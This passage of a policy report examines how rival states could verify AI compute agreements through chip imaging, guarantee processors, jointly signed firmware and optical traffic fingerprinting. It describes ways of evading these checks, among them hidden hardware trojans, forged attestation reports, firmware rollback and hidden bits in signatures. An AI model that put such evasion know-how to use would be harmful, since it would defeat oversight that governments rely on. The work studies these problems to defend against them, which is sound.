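The best public test of this is an experiment by Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2022), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. They had four finished chips and the design files for each. They couldn't alter the chips, so a "red team" made ten small changes to each design file. A "blue team" then looked for differences between the chips and the files, without knowing what the changes were or where to find them (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*).

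A chip's logic consists of standard cells, ready-made circuits that each do one simple job. In each file, four changes imitated an added cell and six imitated the replacement of one cell by another. The blue team removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer, which contains the cells, with an electron microscope. Software then compared the pictures with the file. Chip makers label each generation of their technology in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means finer features. Puschner and colleagues reported these results:

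| Generation | Cells on the chip | Planted changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

All three missed changes were replacements. Dirt caused many of the false alarms, and on the 28 nm chip a single hair could hide a whole row of cells. The researchers expected a clean room and a better microscope to help.

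Finding all 30 changes on the three older chips is a good result, though a method that misses one change in ten would still find them all about 4% of the time. The red team also chose the positions at random, whereas an attacker would look for the changes that are hardest to see.

The results are less encouraging for accelerators, which are several generations beyond 28 nm. The blue team needed 36 hours to photograph just under one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip. At that rate, an 800-square-millimetre chip would take one microscope about 3.4 years, and software with the same error rate would flag about 300,000 unaltered cells. The pictures would still not show the wiring layers above the cells.

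### Changes that leave no visible trace

Dorschel and colleagues reexamined the same pictures to see whether poor image quality had caused the misses. With an improved comparison method, they found every planted change on all four chips, with fewer false alarms on all but the 65 nm chip. But when they compared the different types of cell with one another, they found that in every generation some cells that do different jobs looked the same or nearly the same. The problem was markedly worse at 28 nm.

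The researchers concluded that the similarity came mainly from the cells themselves, so sharper images of the same kind might not remove it. They also showed on paper that such a change could put a back door into an open-source processor. Other kinds of microscopy may tell some of these cells apart, but using them across a whole chip would probably be expensive and difficult.

Examiners can work out in advance which cells look alike, and designers can then avoid using them with little loss of speed or space. Two rivals could adopt this rule for a jointly designed chip, but the monitor would need a say in the design before manufacture. The rule also only addresses swaps of one standard cell for another. A factory willing to alter its own processes could tamper with the chip in other ways, some of which are invisible in ordinary images.

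### Looking inside without destroying the chip

Electron microscopy of this kind destroys the chip, so nobody can use a chip after examining it. X-rays could in principle let the monitor check a chip and then return it to service. Levi and Aeppli (2022), in *The Naked Chip*, describe X-ray images of the wiring in a 16 nm chip. As a test, their team put a small flaw into the design file, and it was obvious when they compared the file with the image.

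Detailed X-ray scanning is too slow to check a whole chip easily. Scanning a patch 40 micrometres wide, narrower than a typical human hair, took 60 hours. An 800-square-millimetre chip has room for about 500,000 square patches of that size, and scanning them all at that rate would take some 3,400 years. Levi and Aeppli hoped that brighter X-ray sources and better optics would one day increase the supply of X-rays 10,000-fold. If scanning sped up by as much, the job would take about four months.

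Resolution has since improved more than coverage. The Paul Scherrer Institute's record images show details as small as four nanometres, but the researchers had to cut the sample, less than five micrometres across, out of a chip. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), by members of the same team, says that such methods "lack the necessary throughput for large-scale microchip inspection" and proposes using the regular layout of chips to collect data faster.

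These images came from a synchrotron, an X-ray source the size of a large building. At the US standards institute NIST, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues used a modified electron microscope in an ordinary laboratory (*Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector for fast, lab-based nanoscale x-ray*, 2026). They imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a chip in just over ten hours, down from about 240 with their previous detector. But the chip was an old 130 nm one that they had thinned first, and their resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres is too coarse for the finest wiring in a current processor. For now, X-rays are better suited to examining one suspicious spot than to checking a whole accelerator.

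### A faithful copy of a dishonest design

Even a perfect image could show only that the chip matches the design file. Both studies of the electron microscope pictures assumed that the original design was honest and that someone might have altered it on the way to the factory or at the factory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, considers a harder case, in which the designer, the manufacturer and the data centre may all be working for the host's government.

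The monitor must then confirm that the shapes on the chip match the circuit description and that the description contains no back door. Baker and colleagues list the first task as an open research problem. The monitor could run the design software again and compare the results, but the software may not produce the same layout twice, and running it for a single modern design can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

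Examiners can't inspect only the chip's security circuits, although doing so would save a great deal of time. Baker and colleagues warn that the monitor would also have to confirm that the root of trust controls the rest of the chip and isn't a decoy. Even a flawless security circuit doesn't help if the accelerator can start without it.

Another option is to watch the chips being made, which would be easier because few factories make them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider the supply chain narrow enough to monitor. But counting chips as they leave a factory is much simpler than confirming what is inside them. Dorschel and colleagues note that one person with access to the design files could swap cells while everyone else at the factory worked as normal. Inspectors would therefore have to guard the files as well as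 the production line.

### How many chips would the monitor have to examine?

Suppose the host has altered a share p of a large fleet, and the monitor examines n chips picked at random. If each examination of an altered chip has a chance d of revealing the change, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − p × d)^n

To have a 95% chance, the monitor needs roughly 3 ÷ (p × d) examinations. Rounded, that gives:

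| Share of chips altered | Examiners always recognise a change | They recognise it half the time | They recognise it one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 60 | 300 |
| 1% | 300 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |

A large fleet could easily spare 300 AI chips, but imaging them all at the 28 nm rate would take one microscope about 1,000 years. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing the work, for example by stripping each of several chips down to a different layer and scanning them all at once. They acknowledge that this would require more equipment and destroy more chips.

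If the examiners' method can't detect a change, d is zero and they won't find the change however many chips they examine. As with copies of a detector, sampling doesn't help with a flaw in the agreed design, because every chip will share it.

These odds suit a monitor looking for large-scale cheating. A host that wanted to hide a big training run would probably need to alter thousands of chips. If it altered 10,000 out of 100,000, about 30 perfect examinations would probably find one. But espionage might require only one altered chip in the right place to steal a key, and examining 300 of the 100,000 chips would have a 0.3% chance of finding it. Sampling would therefore do little to reassure a host that bought its accelerators from its rival's industry.

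### Leaving the accelerator unverified

Some researchers would verify a much simpler device beside the AI chip instead of the chip itself, an approach they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version in which a sealed enclosure contains the AI chip, its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going in or out pass through the guarantee processor, which can check them against agreed rules and sign a statement of the result. If someone tries to break in, the enclosure wipes the secret keys and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

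This makes the accelerator the object under inspection, like a warhead in its container, and the guarantee processor the information barrier that both sides have to trust.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report commissioned by the British government research funder ARIA, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a guarantee processor that would be open source, so that each side could search it for back doors. The parties could change its rules later without replacing the hardware, but only if enough of the agreed parties approved. One design, the interlock, puts the processor directly in the path of the accelerator's data. Petrie and Aarne say it could verify the work "without requiring trust in the accelerator's internal operation".

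The imaging results support part of this case. A simple processor would fit easily into one square millimetre at 40 nm, the newest generation in which the blue team found all ten changes in the original experiment. Photographing 300 of these processors at the same speed would take ten microscopes about nine weeks. Joint design and random selection are therefore plausible for such a chip, especially if the parties leave out cells that look alike.

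But a small, old-fashioned chip may be too slow for the interlock. Baker and colleagues put the traffic of individual AI chips at around a terabyte a second, and the traffic between servers at around a tenth of that. One way to build the interlock is to replace the accelerator's network controller, but a controller fast enough for modern AI would be harder to examine than a small, old-fashioned chip. A guarantee processor that only took power readings could be very simple, but it would provide much less information.

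### How far the work has got

Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the big data centres then being planned. They estimated that designing new accelerators with it built in would take one to four years, and that those accelerators would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the older ones. If a manufacturer had started in April 2025, when they wrote, the new accelerators would have displaced the older ones some time between the end of 2028 and early 2033.

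Adding parts to existing accelerators would be quicker. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version could probably be designed and tested in less than two years if someone did the work. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, with another $2 million to $10 million expected for a wider group of hardware projects. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype based on power measurements. As of October 2026, there appears to be no public test of a complete device against attackers with the skills of a state, so FlexHEG remains a proposal with some early engineering.

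### Ways around the guarantee processor

The simplest way to defeat the device is to separate it from the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne accept that added parts are easier to separate than built-in ones, and they rely on the enclosure to prevent this. The monitor would then be trusting a seal on equipment in the host's building, as it does with a warhead detector, but on thousands of units. Petrie and Aarne argue that if the aim is only to verify past use, it is enough for tampering with a large number of devices to leave evidence.

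Preventing future violations is harder, because the enclosure must be able to disable the accelerator before an attacker gets control. This creates new risks for the host, since a false alarm could destroy a working chip and a flaw in the enclosure could let a rival destroy many at once. Baker and colleagues urge caution with any verification device that can also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

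An accelerator could also be used to cheat with its enclosure intact. The guarantee processor monitors the data going in and out, but it has to infer what happens in between. If it requests the contents of the accelerator's memory, the data may pass through circuits that nobody has verified, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might fake such readings. A host might also disguise a forbidden model as harmless data, and Baker and colleagues point out that a monitor can't assume a cluster's visible output is its real product.

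The interlock makes this harder, since any results that leave by the normal connections have to pass through the guarantee processor. A trained model is also larger than a key, so it is harder to disguise. But the protection depends on the enclosure having no other way out, and on software that can tell permitted work from forbidden work by watching the traffic. Baker and colleagues call the software problem unsolved. A jointly designed security chip therefore reduces how much of the accelerator the monitor has to trust, but the monitor still needs independent evidence of what the accelerator has been doing.

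## Could two rivals jointly approve AI chip firmware and its updates?

A later firmware update can make even a faithfully built AI chip work against the party that relies on it, so two rivals might insist on approving each version jointly. No such scheme exists, and neither the United States nor China appears to have proposed one. But manufacturers already use most of the tools it would need, so we can follow a hypothetical release from source code to running chip and see how far the arms control precedents would help.

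### How accelerators check firmware today

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has required a valid signature on important firmware for its graphics chips since about 2014 and holds the signing keys. Its recent data-centre accelerators can also send a signed report of the firmware they have loaded. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that manufacturers might be able to add some governance functions without new hardware, through firmware or driver updates that use features like these.

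Most of the code is closed. In 2022 Nvidia published the source code of its basic Linux driver, but a firmware file of tens of megabytes does much of the work, and the company releases that file only in compiled form. The file is thousands of times as large as the 4,000-byte program Kütt and Glaser wrote for their radiation detector.

Two open projects publish designs for a root of trust, the component that checks signatures before anything else runs. Google and the British non-profit lowRISC launched OpenTitan in 2019 to design a separate root-of-trust chip. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, a root of trust that designers can build into a larger chip such as an accelerator. Engineers in Washington and Beijing can study both projects' circuit descriptions and firmware without needing permission.

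Caliptra also has a feature close to what two governments would need. Its firmware can carry two signatures, one from the chip's vendor and one from the company that owns the machine. Vendor and owner are business partners who both want the machine to work, so the feature has not been tested between rival states. The open code covers only the start of the boot process, and the accelerator's main firmware can remain closed.

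### Letting a rival read the source code

If an American manufacturer finished a firmware update for AI chips in both countries, and the agreement required Chinese approval, Chinese reviewers would first need to see the source code.

The 1990 nuclear test rules, which gave the host 45 days to study the monitor's recorders and diagrams, are a good model for the paperwork. But those recorders were built to measure explosions, not to compete for customers. Accelerator firmware is a company's trade secret, and reviewers from a rival country could leak it to the company's competitors there. O'Gara and colleagues list such leaks among the unsolved problems of hardware governance. If the agreement covered Chinese accelerators such as Huawei's, American reviewers would read Huawei's code, so Chinese companies would face the same risk.

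The manufacturer could put the code in escrow, where a third party would hold it and release it only under agreed conditions. This would help if the manufacturer later refused access, but reviewers couldn't read the code until it was released. A supervised reading room would be more useful. Reviewers could use the company's computers and run their own analysis tools, but could not take copies away.

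Britain ran a similar arrangement for a decade. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where security-cleared British staff examined the source code of its telecommunications equipment. In 2018 the centre's oversight board, led by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reported that the staff could not confirm that the code they had examined was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's compilation process was too complicated to repeat reliably. In 2019 the board described serious defects in Huawei's software engineering, which British officials blamed on poor practice rather than interference by the Chinese state.

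The Banbury centre shows that a company can let foreign security officials read its code for years, but such access may do little to secure lasting approval of its equipment. In 2020 Britain ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, after American sanctions changed which chips the company could use.

### Flaws that reviewers keep to themselves

A reviewer who finds a flaw in a firmware update can report it, or approve the update and save the flaw for espionage. The nuclear test rules created a similar risk, since the host could have found a weakness in the monitor's recorder and not reported it. But that weakness would have affected only a few measurements, while a flaw in accelerator firmware could expose every data centre that uses the chip to intrusion, including those outside the agreement.

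Both governments have procedures that make this fear reasonable. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether agencies disclose the software flaws they find or keep them secret. The National Security Agency reportedly used one flaw in Windows for about five years before hackers leaked the attack in 2017. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours of learning of them, often before a fix is ready.

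If both countries run the same firmware, a reviewer who hides a flaw also leaves their own country's chips vulnerable. This deters hiding flaws to some extent, but a state that knows about the flaw can quietly protect its own data centres, for example by blocking the network traffic an attacker would need. The deterrent disappears if American data centres run Nvidia chips and Chinese ones run Huawei chips.

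The agreement could require both sides to publish the flaws they found, but neither could tell whether the other had published them all. Reviewers from neutral countries would help more, because a flaw is less useful to a spy when other people are likely to find it.

### Compiling the same file twice

Once the reviewers accept the source code, somebody has to compile it into the file that the chip runs. In a reproducible build, each side compiles the same source separately and gets the same file, bit for bit. Ordinary software often fails this test for trivial reasons, such as a compiler inserting the current time into the file. Developers have to remove these differences and make sure both sides use the same version of every tool. The Debian operating system and the Tor browser have shown that large projects can do it.

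For version 12, the manufacturer would supply the source code and a list of build tools. American and Chinese engineers would each compile it on their own computers and exchange fingerprints of the results. If a single bit differed, the fingerprints would not match, and neither side would sign until they had found the cause.

This is Brotz's exact comparison, and it works better for firmware than for any of the equipment in the arms control cases. The parties can show that two files match completely, whereas Britain and Norway could not show that two detectors built from the same drawings had identical components. The parties also don't need to pick copies at random, because they can check every copy of a file with almost no effort.

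Matching files can still share a hidden flaw if the compiler inserted it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in 1984 how a rigged compiler could add a back door to a program whose source code looked clean. The compiler could also recognise its own source code and insert the same trick when compiling a new version of itself. If both countries downloaded the same rigged compiler, they would produce the same bad file, and comparing their copies would not reveal the back door.

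David Wheeler, an American computer scientist, developed a test for this:

1. Take the source code of the compiler under suspicion.
2. Compile it with a second, unrelated compiler.
3. Use the result to compile the same source code again.
4. Compare that file with the suspect compiler, which should also have been built from its own source.

The files should match if neither compiler is rigged. Comparing them would expose a rigged compiler unless the second one was rigged in the same way. Each country could choose its own second compiler and keep the choice secret until the test.

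Some firmware also includes other suppliers' code, such as code for memory or network components, which the manufacturer may have only in compiled form. Any code supplied this way would be a black box of the kind MacArthur and colleagues wanted to forbid. The parties would have to obtain the source code from the supplier, remove the component's code or accept the risk.

### Signing with two keys

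After the comparison, each government signs the fingerprint with a key that only it holds. The factory stores the data needed to check both signatures in the chip's fuses, tiny links that can be blown only once, so that nobody can later use software to replace that data.

Requiring both rivals to sign every firmware update closely resembles the double seals on containers of nuclear test equipment, which neither side could open without disturbing the other's seal. Simmons's chain of signing modules followed the same principle. The precedent holds well here. As long as the chips check both signatures, an American manufacturer could no longer use an official update to sabotage Chinese data centres without China's approval.

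Requiring two keys also protects against theft. In 2022 hackers stole code-signing certificates from Nvidia, and criminals used them to make Windows malware look legitimate. If each government has a 1% chance of having its key stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that both are stolen that year is one in 10,000.

But the parties must also keep both keys usable. If each key has a 1% chance per year of being accidentally destroyed or locked away, the chance that updates stop altogether is about 2% per year. Each side could store backup keys, but it would then have more places to guard. The parties would also need a rule for replacing a stolen key, because the thief's signatures would otherwise remain valid.

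Simmons discovered that a digital signature can carry hidden bits. The signature on a firmware file could bring such bits into the chip, where a rigged root of trust might treat a signature with a certain ending as a secret command. The parties could avoid this by using a signature method that allows only one valid signature per file.

### When the chip's own check fails

Officials could inspect the seals at a nuclear test site together, but an AI accelerator checks its own firmware in the host's building, with nobody from the monitor's side present. A mistake in that check can make both governments' signatures useless.

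In 2025, Google researchers described such a mistake that they had found in AMD's server and desktop processors. The processors accept small signed updates called microcode. Part of the signature check relied on a key that should have been secret, but AMD had used an example key printed in a public standards document. The researchers used it to write their own updates, which the processors accepted as genuine. In one demonstration, they made the instruction that generates random numbers always return 4. AMD issued a fix.

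An attacker needed the highest level of control over the machine's software to use this flaw. That limits the danger in ordinary business, where an outsider has to break in first. In an arms control agreement, though, the host owns the machine and has that control from the start.

In 2018 security researchers published a different kind of flaw, in the start-up code of Nvidia's Tegra X1 chip, which the Nintendo Switch games console used. The flaw let anyone with the console and a cable run unsigned software on it. The faulty code was in permanent memory, so Nvidia could correct chips it had not yet made but could not fully repair those already sold. Neither case involved a data-centre accelerator, but both chips checked signatures in the same general way that a joint scheme would.

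Reviewers would therefore need to examine the permanent start-up code more thoroughly than any later release. The open projects are most useful here, because researchers from many countries can look for mistakes before a factory permanently builds the code into the chip.

### Going back to an old version

Old firmware keeps its valid signatures, so if version 11 contains a flaw that lets the host falsify reports, a dishonest host could reinstall version 11 after version 12 comes out. In 2023 the security company ESET described BlackLotus, malware that used this method against Windows. Microsoft had fixed the flaw a year earlier, but computers still accepted the old, signed start-up program, so the attackers installed a copy of it.

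Manufacturers can use a counter that only goes up to prevent a chip from reverting to older, insecure firmware. When the chip installs an important security release, it blows a fuse to raise the counter, and then refuses any firmware with a lower number.

This conflicts with the nuclear test rules, under which an objection to a late change returned the monitor to the approved layout. That was safe because the old layout still worked, but going back to the last approved version of firmware may be dangerous.

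The host also has a legitimate reason to want the old version back. Version 12 might crash during long training runs, and the host would not want to wait weeks for version 13. The two sides could fix only the security flaw in the old code and give it a higher version number. The host would get its old features back without the old flaw, but both sides would have to sign the code again.

### Getting a truthful report from the chip

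Finally, the monitor uses a process called remote attestation to check that a particular chip is running version 12. It sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip combines that number with the fingerprint of its firmware and signs the result with its own private key. The random number prevents the host from replaying an earlier answer.

Scher and Thiergart describe how a related feature, the trusted execution environment, could let a chip run only code that both countries had approved while hiding sensitive data from each. They expect minimal versions to be available soon, but warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-funded state. They raise a similar concern about chips that report their location, because anyone who extracts a chip's private key can send false reports.

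In October 2025, university researchers demonstrated such an attack, called TEE.fail, with equipment costing less than $1,000. They attached it to the memory of an Intel server and extracted keys used to sign these reports. With forged reports, they could also undermine the protection on Nvidia accelerators and run AI programs outside it. The attack required physical access to the server, which a host always has.

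The nearest precedent is the test ban network, where analysts can compare a station's signed data with signals from other countries. The precedents help least with confirming which firmware a chip is running, because a report that it is running version 12 has no similar outside check.

These reports could also carry hidden bits. If 100,000 chips each sent one report an hour with ten bits hidden in it, they would leak about three megabytes a day, which is more than enough for encryption keys. The host could limit the leak by asking for fewer reports and by supplying part of the randomness in each signature, as Desmedt proposed.

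### When a patch can't wait

Equipment for nuclear tests and Open Skies flights stayed the same between uses, and inspectors who found a fault could leave the equipment unused. But an AI accelerator runs around the clock and is connected to other machines, so the host can't just take it out of service while diplomats discuss a repair.

The old review timetables would also be too slow for frequent firmware updates. If a chip needed six releases a year and each review took the 45 days that the 1990 Protocol allowed for equipment, reviews would take up 270 days of the year.

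Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States has one million jointly governed accelerators and China has 200,000. On 1 March the manufacturer discovers that anyone who reaches a data centre's management network can take over its chips. It finishes an urgent patch on 5 March. The American government signs the patch on 6 March and sends it to Beijing, but the Chinese government doesn't sign it until 5 April.

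Chinese reviewers can find the flaw within hours by comparing the patch with the old code. For the next 30 days, they know how to attack a million American chips that remain unpatched until their own government signs the update. The delay leaves American chips exposed for 30 million chip-days and Chinese chips for 6 million. But the Americans knew about the flaw five days before China did, and China could suspect them of using that time to break into its data centres.

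Companies have faced a small version of this problem. In 2017 researchers told Intel about serious flaws in its processors, later known as Spectre and Meltdown. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2018 that Intel had warned some Chinese customers before it told the US government. Intel needed those customers to prepare their machines, but American officials had to consider whether the Chinese government had learned of the flaws through those customers.

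The effect of a delay depends on what the flaw allows:

| What the flaw allows | Who is exposed | Who could gain from a delay |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider takes over the chips | The host | The monitor, if it wants to spy or sabotage |
| The host falsifies the chips' reports | The monitor | The host, if it wants to cheat |
| The chips crash or give wrong answers | The host | The monitor, if it wants to slow the host's work |

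Many serious flaws would fit more than one row. Each country is both host and monitor, so each would also have to guess whether the other was delaying to protect its own security, to gain an advantage or because its experts had not finished reading.

The American delays over Russian cameras suggest that it would be hard to tell whether a rival was holding up an update for innocent or political reasons. Even the shorter delay, 13 days, would be a long time to leave a flaw unpatched if attackers were already using it.

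AI may make such emergencies more common. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from public release in 2026 to stop hackers from exploiting it. Models that are good at finding flaws also help defenders, but each flaw they find in governed firmware would need another patch that both rivals would have to sign.

### What an emergency rule could do

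Under the 1990 Protocol, a late change to the monitor's equipment stood unless the host rejected it within one day, with reasons in writing. A chip that requires signatures from both governments reverses this default, so either government can block a patch by not signing, without giving a reason.

The parties could try to restore the old rule by programming the chip to accept one signature after, say, three days without an objection. But the chip would need a clock that the host couldn't speed up. It would also need to receive any objection, which the host could block because it controls the network cable.

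A neutral third signer would avoid both difficulties. The chip would require two signatures out of three. If one country neither signed nor objected in writing by the deadline, the neutral party would examine the patch and could sign in its place. Simmons's signing scheme also included a neutral country. A neutral signer for firmware would need a strong technical staff, and each rival would worry that the other might bribe or hack it. The rivals would also have to decide whether the neutral party could sign despite a country's objection or only when a country failed to respond. The second option is closer to the 1990 rule and would be easier to accept, but a determined government could block a patch by making up a reason to object.

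Another option is a temporary patch that runs with the host's signature alone and stops working after 14 days unless the monitor signs it too. Until the monitor signed, the chips' reports would list the patch as temporary, and the monitor would give those reports less weight. The host could fix a vulnerability immediately, but it could also abuse the option by declaring false emergencies. Six temporary patches a year would leave the monitor without reliable reports for up to 84 days, perhaps long enough for a forbidden training run. The agreement would need to limit the number of temporary patches or let inspectors into the data centre whenever the host used one. It would also have to prevent the chips from reverting to the vulnerable version when a patch expired.

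The least dangerous measure is for the parties to agree in advance on switches that turn off particular functions, such as remote management, and to approve them during the ordinary review. The host could then disable a vulnerable function within minutes without installing new code. This would fail if the flaw were in a function the chip needed to work. Reviewers would also have to ensure that no switch turned off the reporting. But in many cases, disabling the function would give both sides time to read the patch properly.

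The parties could also reduce the amount of code that needs joint approval. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan relies partly on separate monitors built only for verification. A monitor would have less code than an accelerator and should need fewer patches, while the manufacturer could continue to update the accelerator at its usual speed. The monitor would then have to assume that the accelerator's firmware might be hostile.

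### What Washington and Beijing have said about chips

The two governments have argued publicly about one side controlling the chips. In May 2025 American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to be able to verify the location of advanced AI chips. On 31 July China's internet regulator cited the American calls for tracking when it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone control them remotely, and its chief security officer argued that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers. The regulator published no technical evidence of a back door.

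The American bill nevertheless moved towards the kind of feature China had objected to. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which permits a "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism" as well as physical inspections. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, recalled the reaction of Nvidia's own staff as "yeah, of course we can do this", though he said they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account.

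The bill would let the United States find a diverted chip but not switch it off. Foster plans to go further, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), by proposing that every advanced processor verify a licence before connecting. O'Gara and colleagues describe similar licensing and mention possibly deactivating chips found in countries under export controls. Such licensing is technically close to joint firmware approval, since in both cases the chip does not work without a valid signature, but it differs politically because one government would hold the key.

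By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, which still had to pass, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Senators were also questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the company's compliance with export controls. Nvidia, which writes the firmware for many of the world's accelerators, therefore faced suspicion in both capitals.

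### The AI dialogue of 2026

Talks on AI safety have proceeded separately. After a May 2026 summit in Beijing, the two governments agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, said that discussing chip exports in other meetings might improve the atmosphere, according to an AFP report carried by TAG24.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round in the United States in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements from the end of President Xi Jinping's visit that month. The governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The main difference in wording was that the White House called the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it.

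Neither statement, as quoted there, mentions chips or firmware. 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed likely subjects for the next round in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: grading risks, deciding which incidents to report and how quickly, and bringing AI into wider talks between the two countries. In August 2025 the same account had warned that the H20 might contain a remote shutdown feature. Bessent expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

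Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for cooperation to address AI safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had issued new rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries had objected. After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decisions made with AI, and that the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced chips to China (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). On the same day, Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

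The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next round of talks. Neither government appears to have announced any agreement on chip firmware from that round.

The incident channel is the only agreed measure that would directly help with an urgent patch. Engineers could use it to warn the other side about a flaw and explain that a sudden update was a repair rather than an attack. The China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. He thought the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, and that whether it lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. Details of an unpatched flaw in a million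 accelerators would be an early and difficult test of that protection.

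## Can rivals verify AI computing without trusting each other's chips?

Even if two governments signed every firmware update, the monitor would still depend on a chip in the host's building to report which version it was running. Naci Cankaya proposed a way to avoid that dependence in a 2026 paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He thinks researchers should largely stop trying to make processors that two rival states can both trust. Instead, each state would check the same data on its own computers.

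Cankaya's reasons are partly technical. Researchers have hidden a trojan in a chip by changing only the traces of other elements mixed into its silicon, which adds no circuits and is very hard to see even with an electron microscope. Even a trustworthy processor would not be enough, because a device that reads an optical cable needs another complex chip to turn light into bits. Cankaya also wants a system that states could install on existing AI hardware within weeks or months, and a new trusted chip would take years.

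### Did Washington and Moscow ever agree on a chip?

Cankaya also cites the history of nuclear arms control, where he says researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed at anything beyond extremely minimal custom chips. A writer who summarised his proposal for general readers, and named it the "Glass Perimeter", went further and claimed that the United States and Russia never arrived at a chip design both could trust, despite decades of talks.

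No known case contradicts that claim, and Kütt and Glaser reached a similar conclusion about information barriers in 2019. But the claim gives the impression that the two governments negotiated over a chip and failed, when they mostly worked on detectors built around existing processors. Even the AVNG didn't test whether both sides could trust such electronics, because the Americans never examined the finished machine.

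The two countries also accepted electronics for simpler jobs, such as Sandia's neutron counter, but they never got as far as relying on a shared processor that handled secrets. This history doesn't show that they couldn't have done so with more time and money. Cankaya's argument about time is stronger than his argument from history.

### Two copies of the traffic

The scheme starts with a group of AI servers that can communicate with the outside world only through monitored cables. The group could be as small as a few hundred accelerators if the servers run a finished model for customers. Cameras, sensors and possibly guards monitor the servers for other ways data could leave.

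The most important part is an optical splitter, which contains no electronics and can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one leaves through both. Inspectors from both sides can check a splitter under a microscope, or remove one without warning and take it to a laboratory.

The monitor then gets its evidence in these steps:

1. A tap gives the monitor's device a copy of the data entering and leaving the servers.
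2. The device divides the data into slices and calculates a fingerprint of each one.
3. It sends out only the fingerprint, a signature and, in the Glass Perimeter version, a counter.
4. The message passes through a gateway that the host controls. The gateway turns the light into an electrical signal and back again, and sends it on at times the monitor's device can't influence. This removes anything hidden in the timing or colour of the light.
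5. Splitters on both sides of the gateway let the host check the fingerprint against its own copy of the data, and let the monitor's device confirm that the gateway changed nothing.

The host keeps the original data, or the means to reproduce it, and a list of what each slice contained. Both sides record when each fingerprint arrives. The device doesn't send a timestamp, because the last digits could carry a hidden message.

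The host can recalculate the fingerprint, so the monitor's device can't hide anything in it. But the host can't recalculate a signature without the private key, so the parties would need a scheme that allows only one valid signature per message. That would prevent the device from using its choice of signature to send the hidden bits Simmons described.

The host might also try to smuggle the results of forbidden work past the tap in network message fields whose values are largely arbitrary, such as port numbers. The device that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* overwrites these fields with random numbers that both sides help to generate, so neither side controls the values.

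### Rerunning the work in a sealed room

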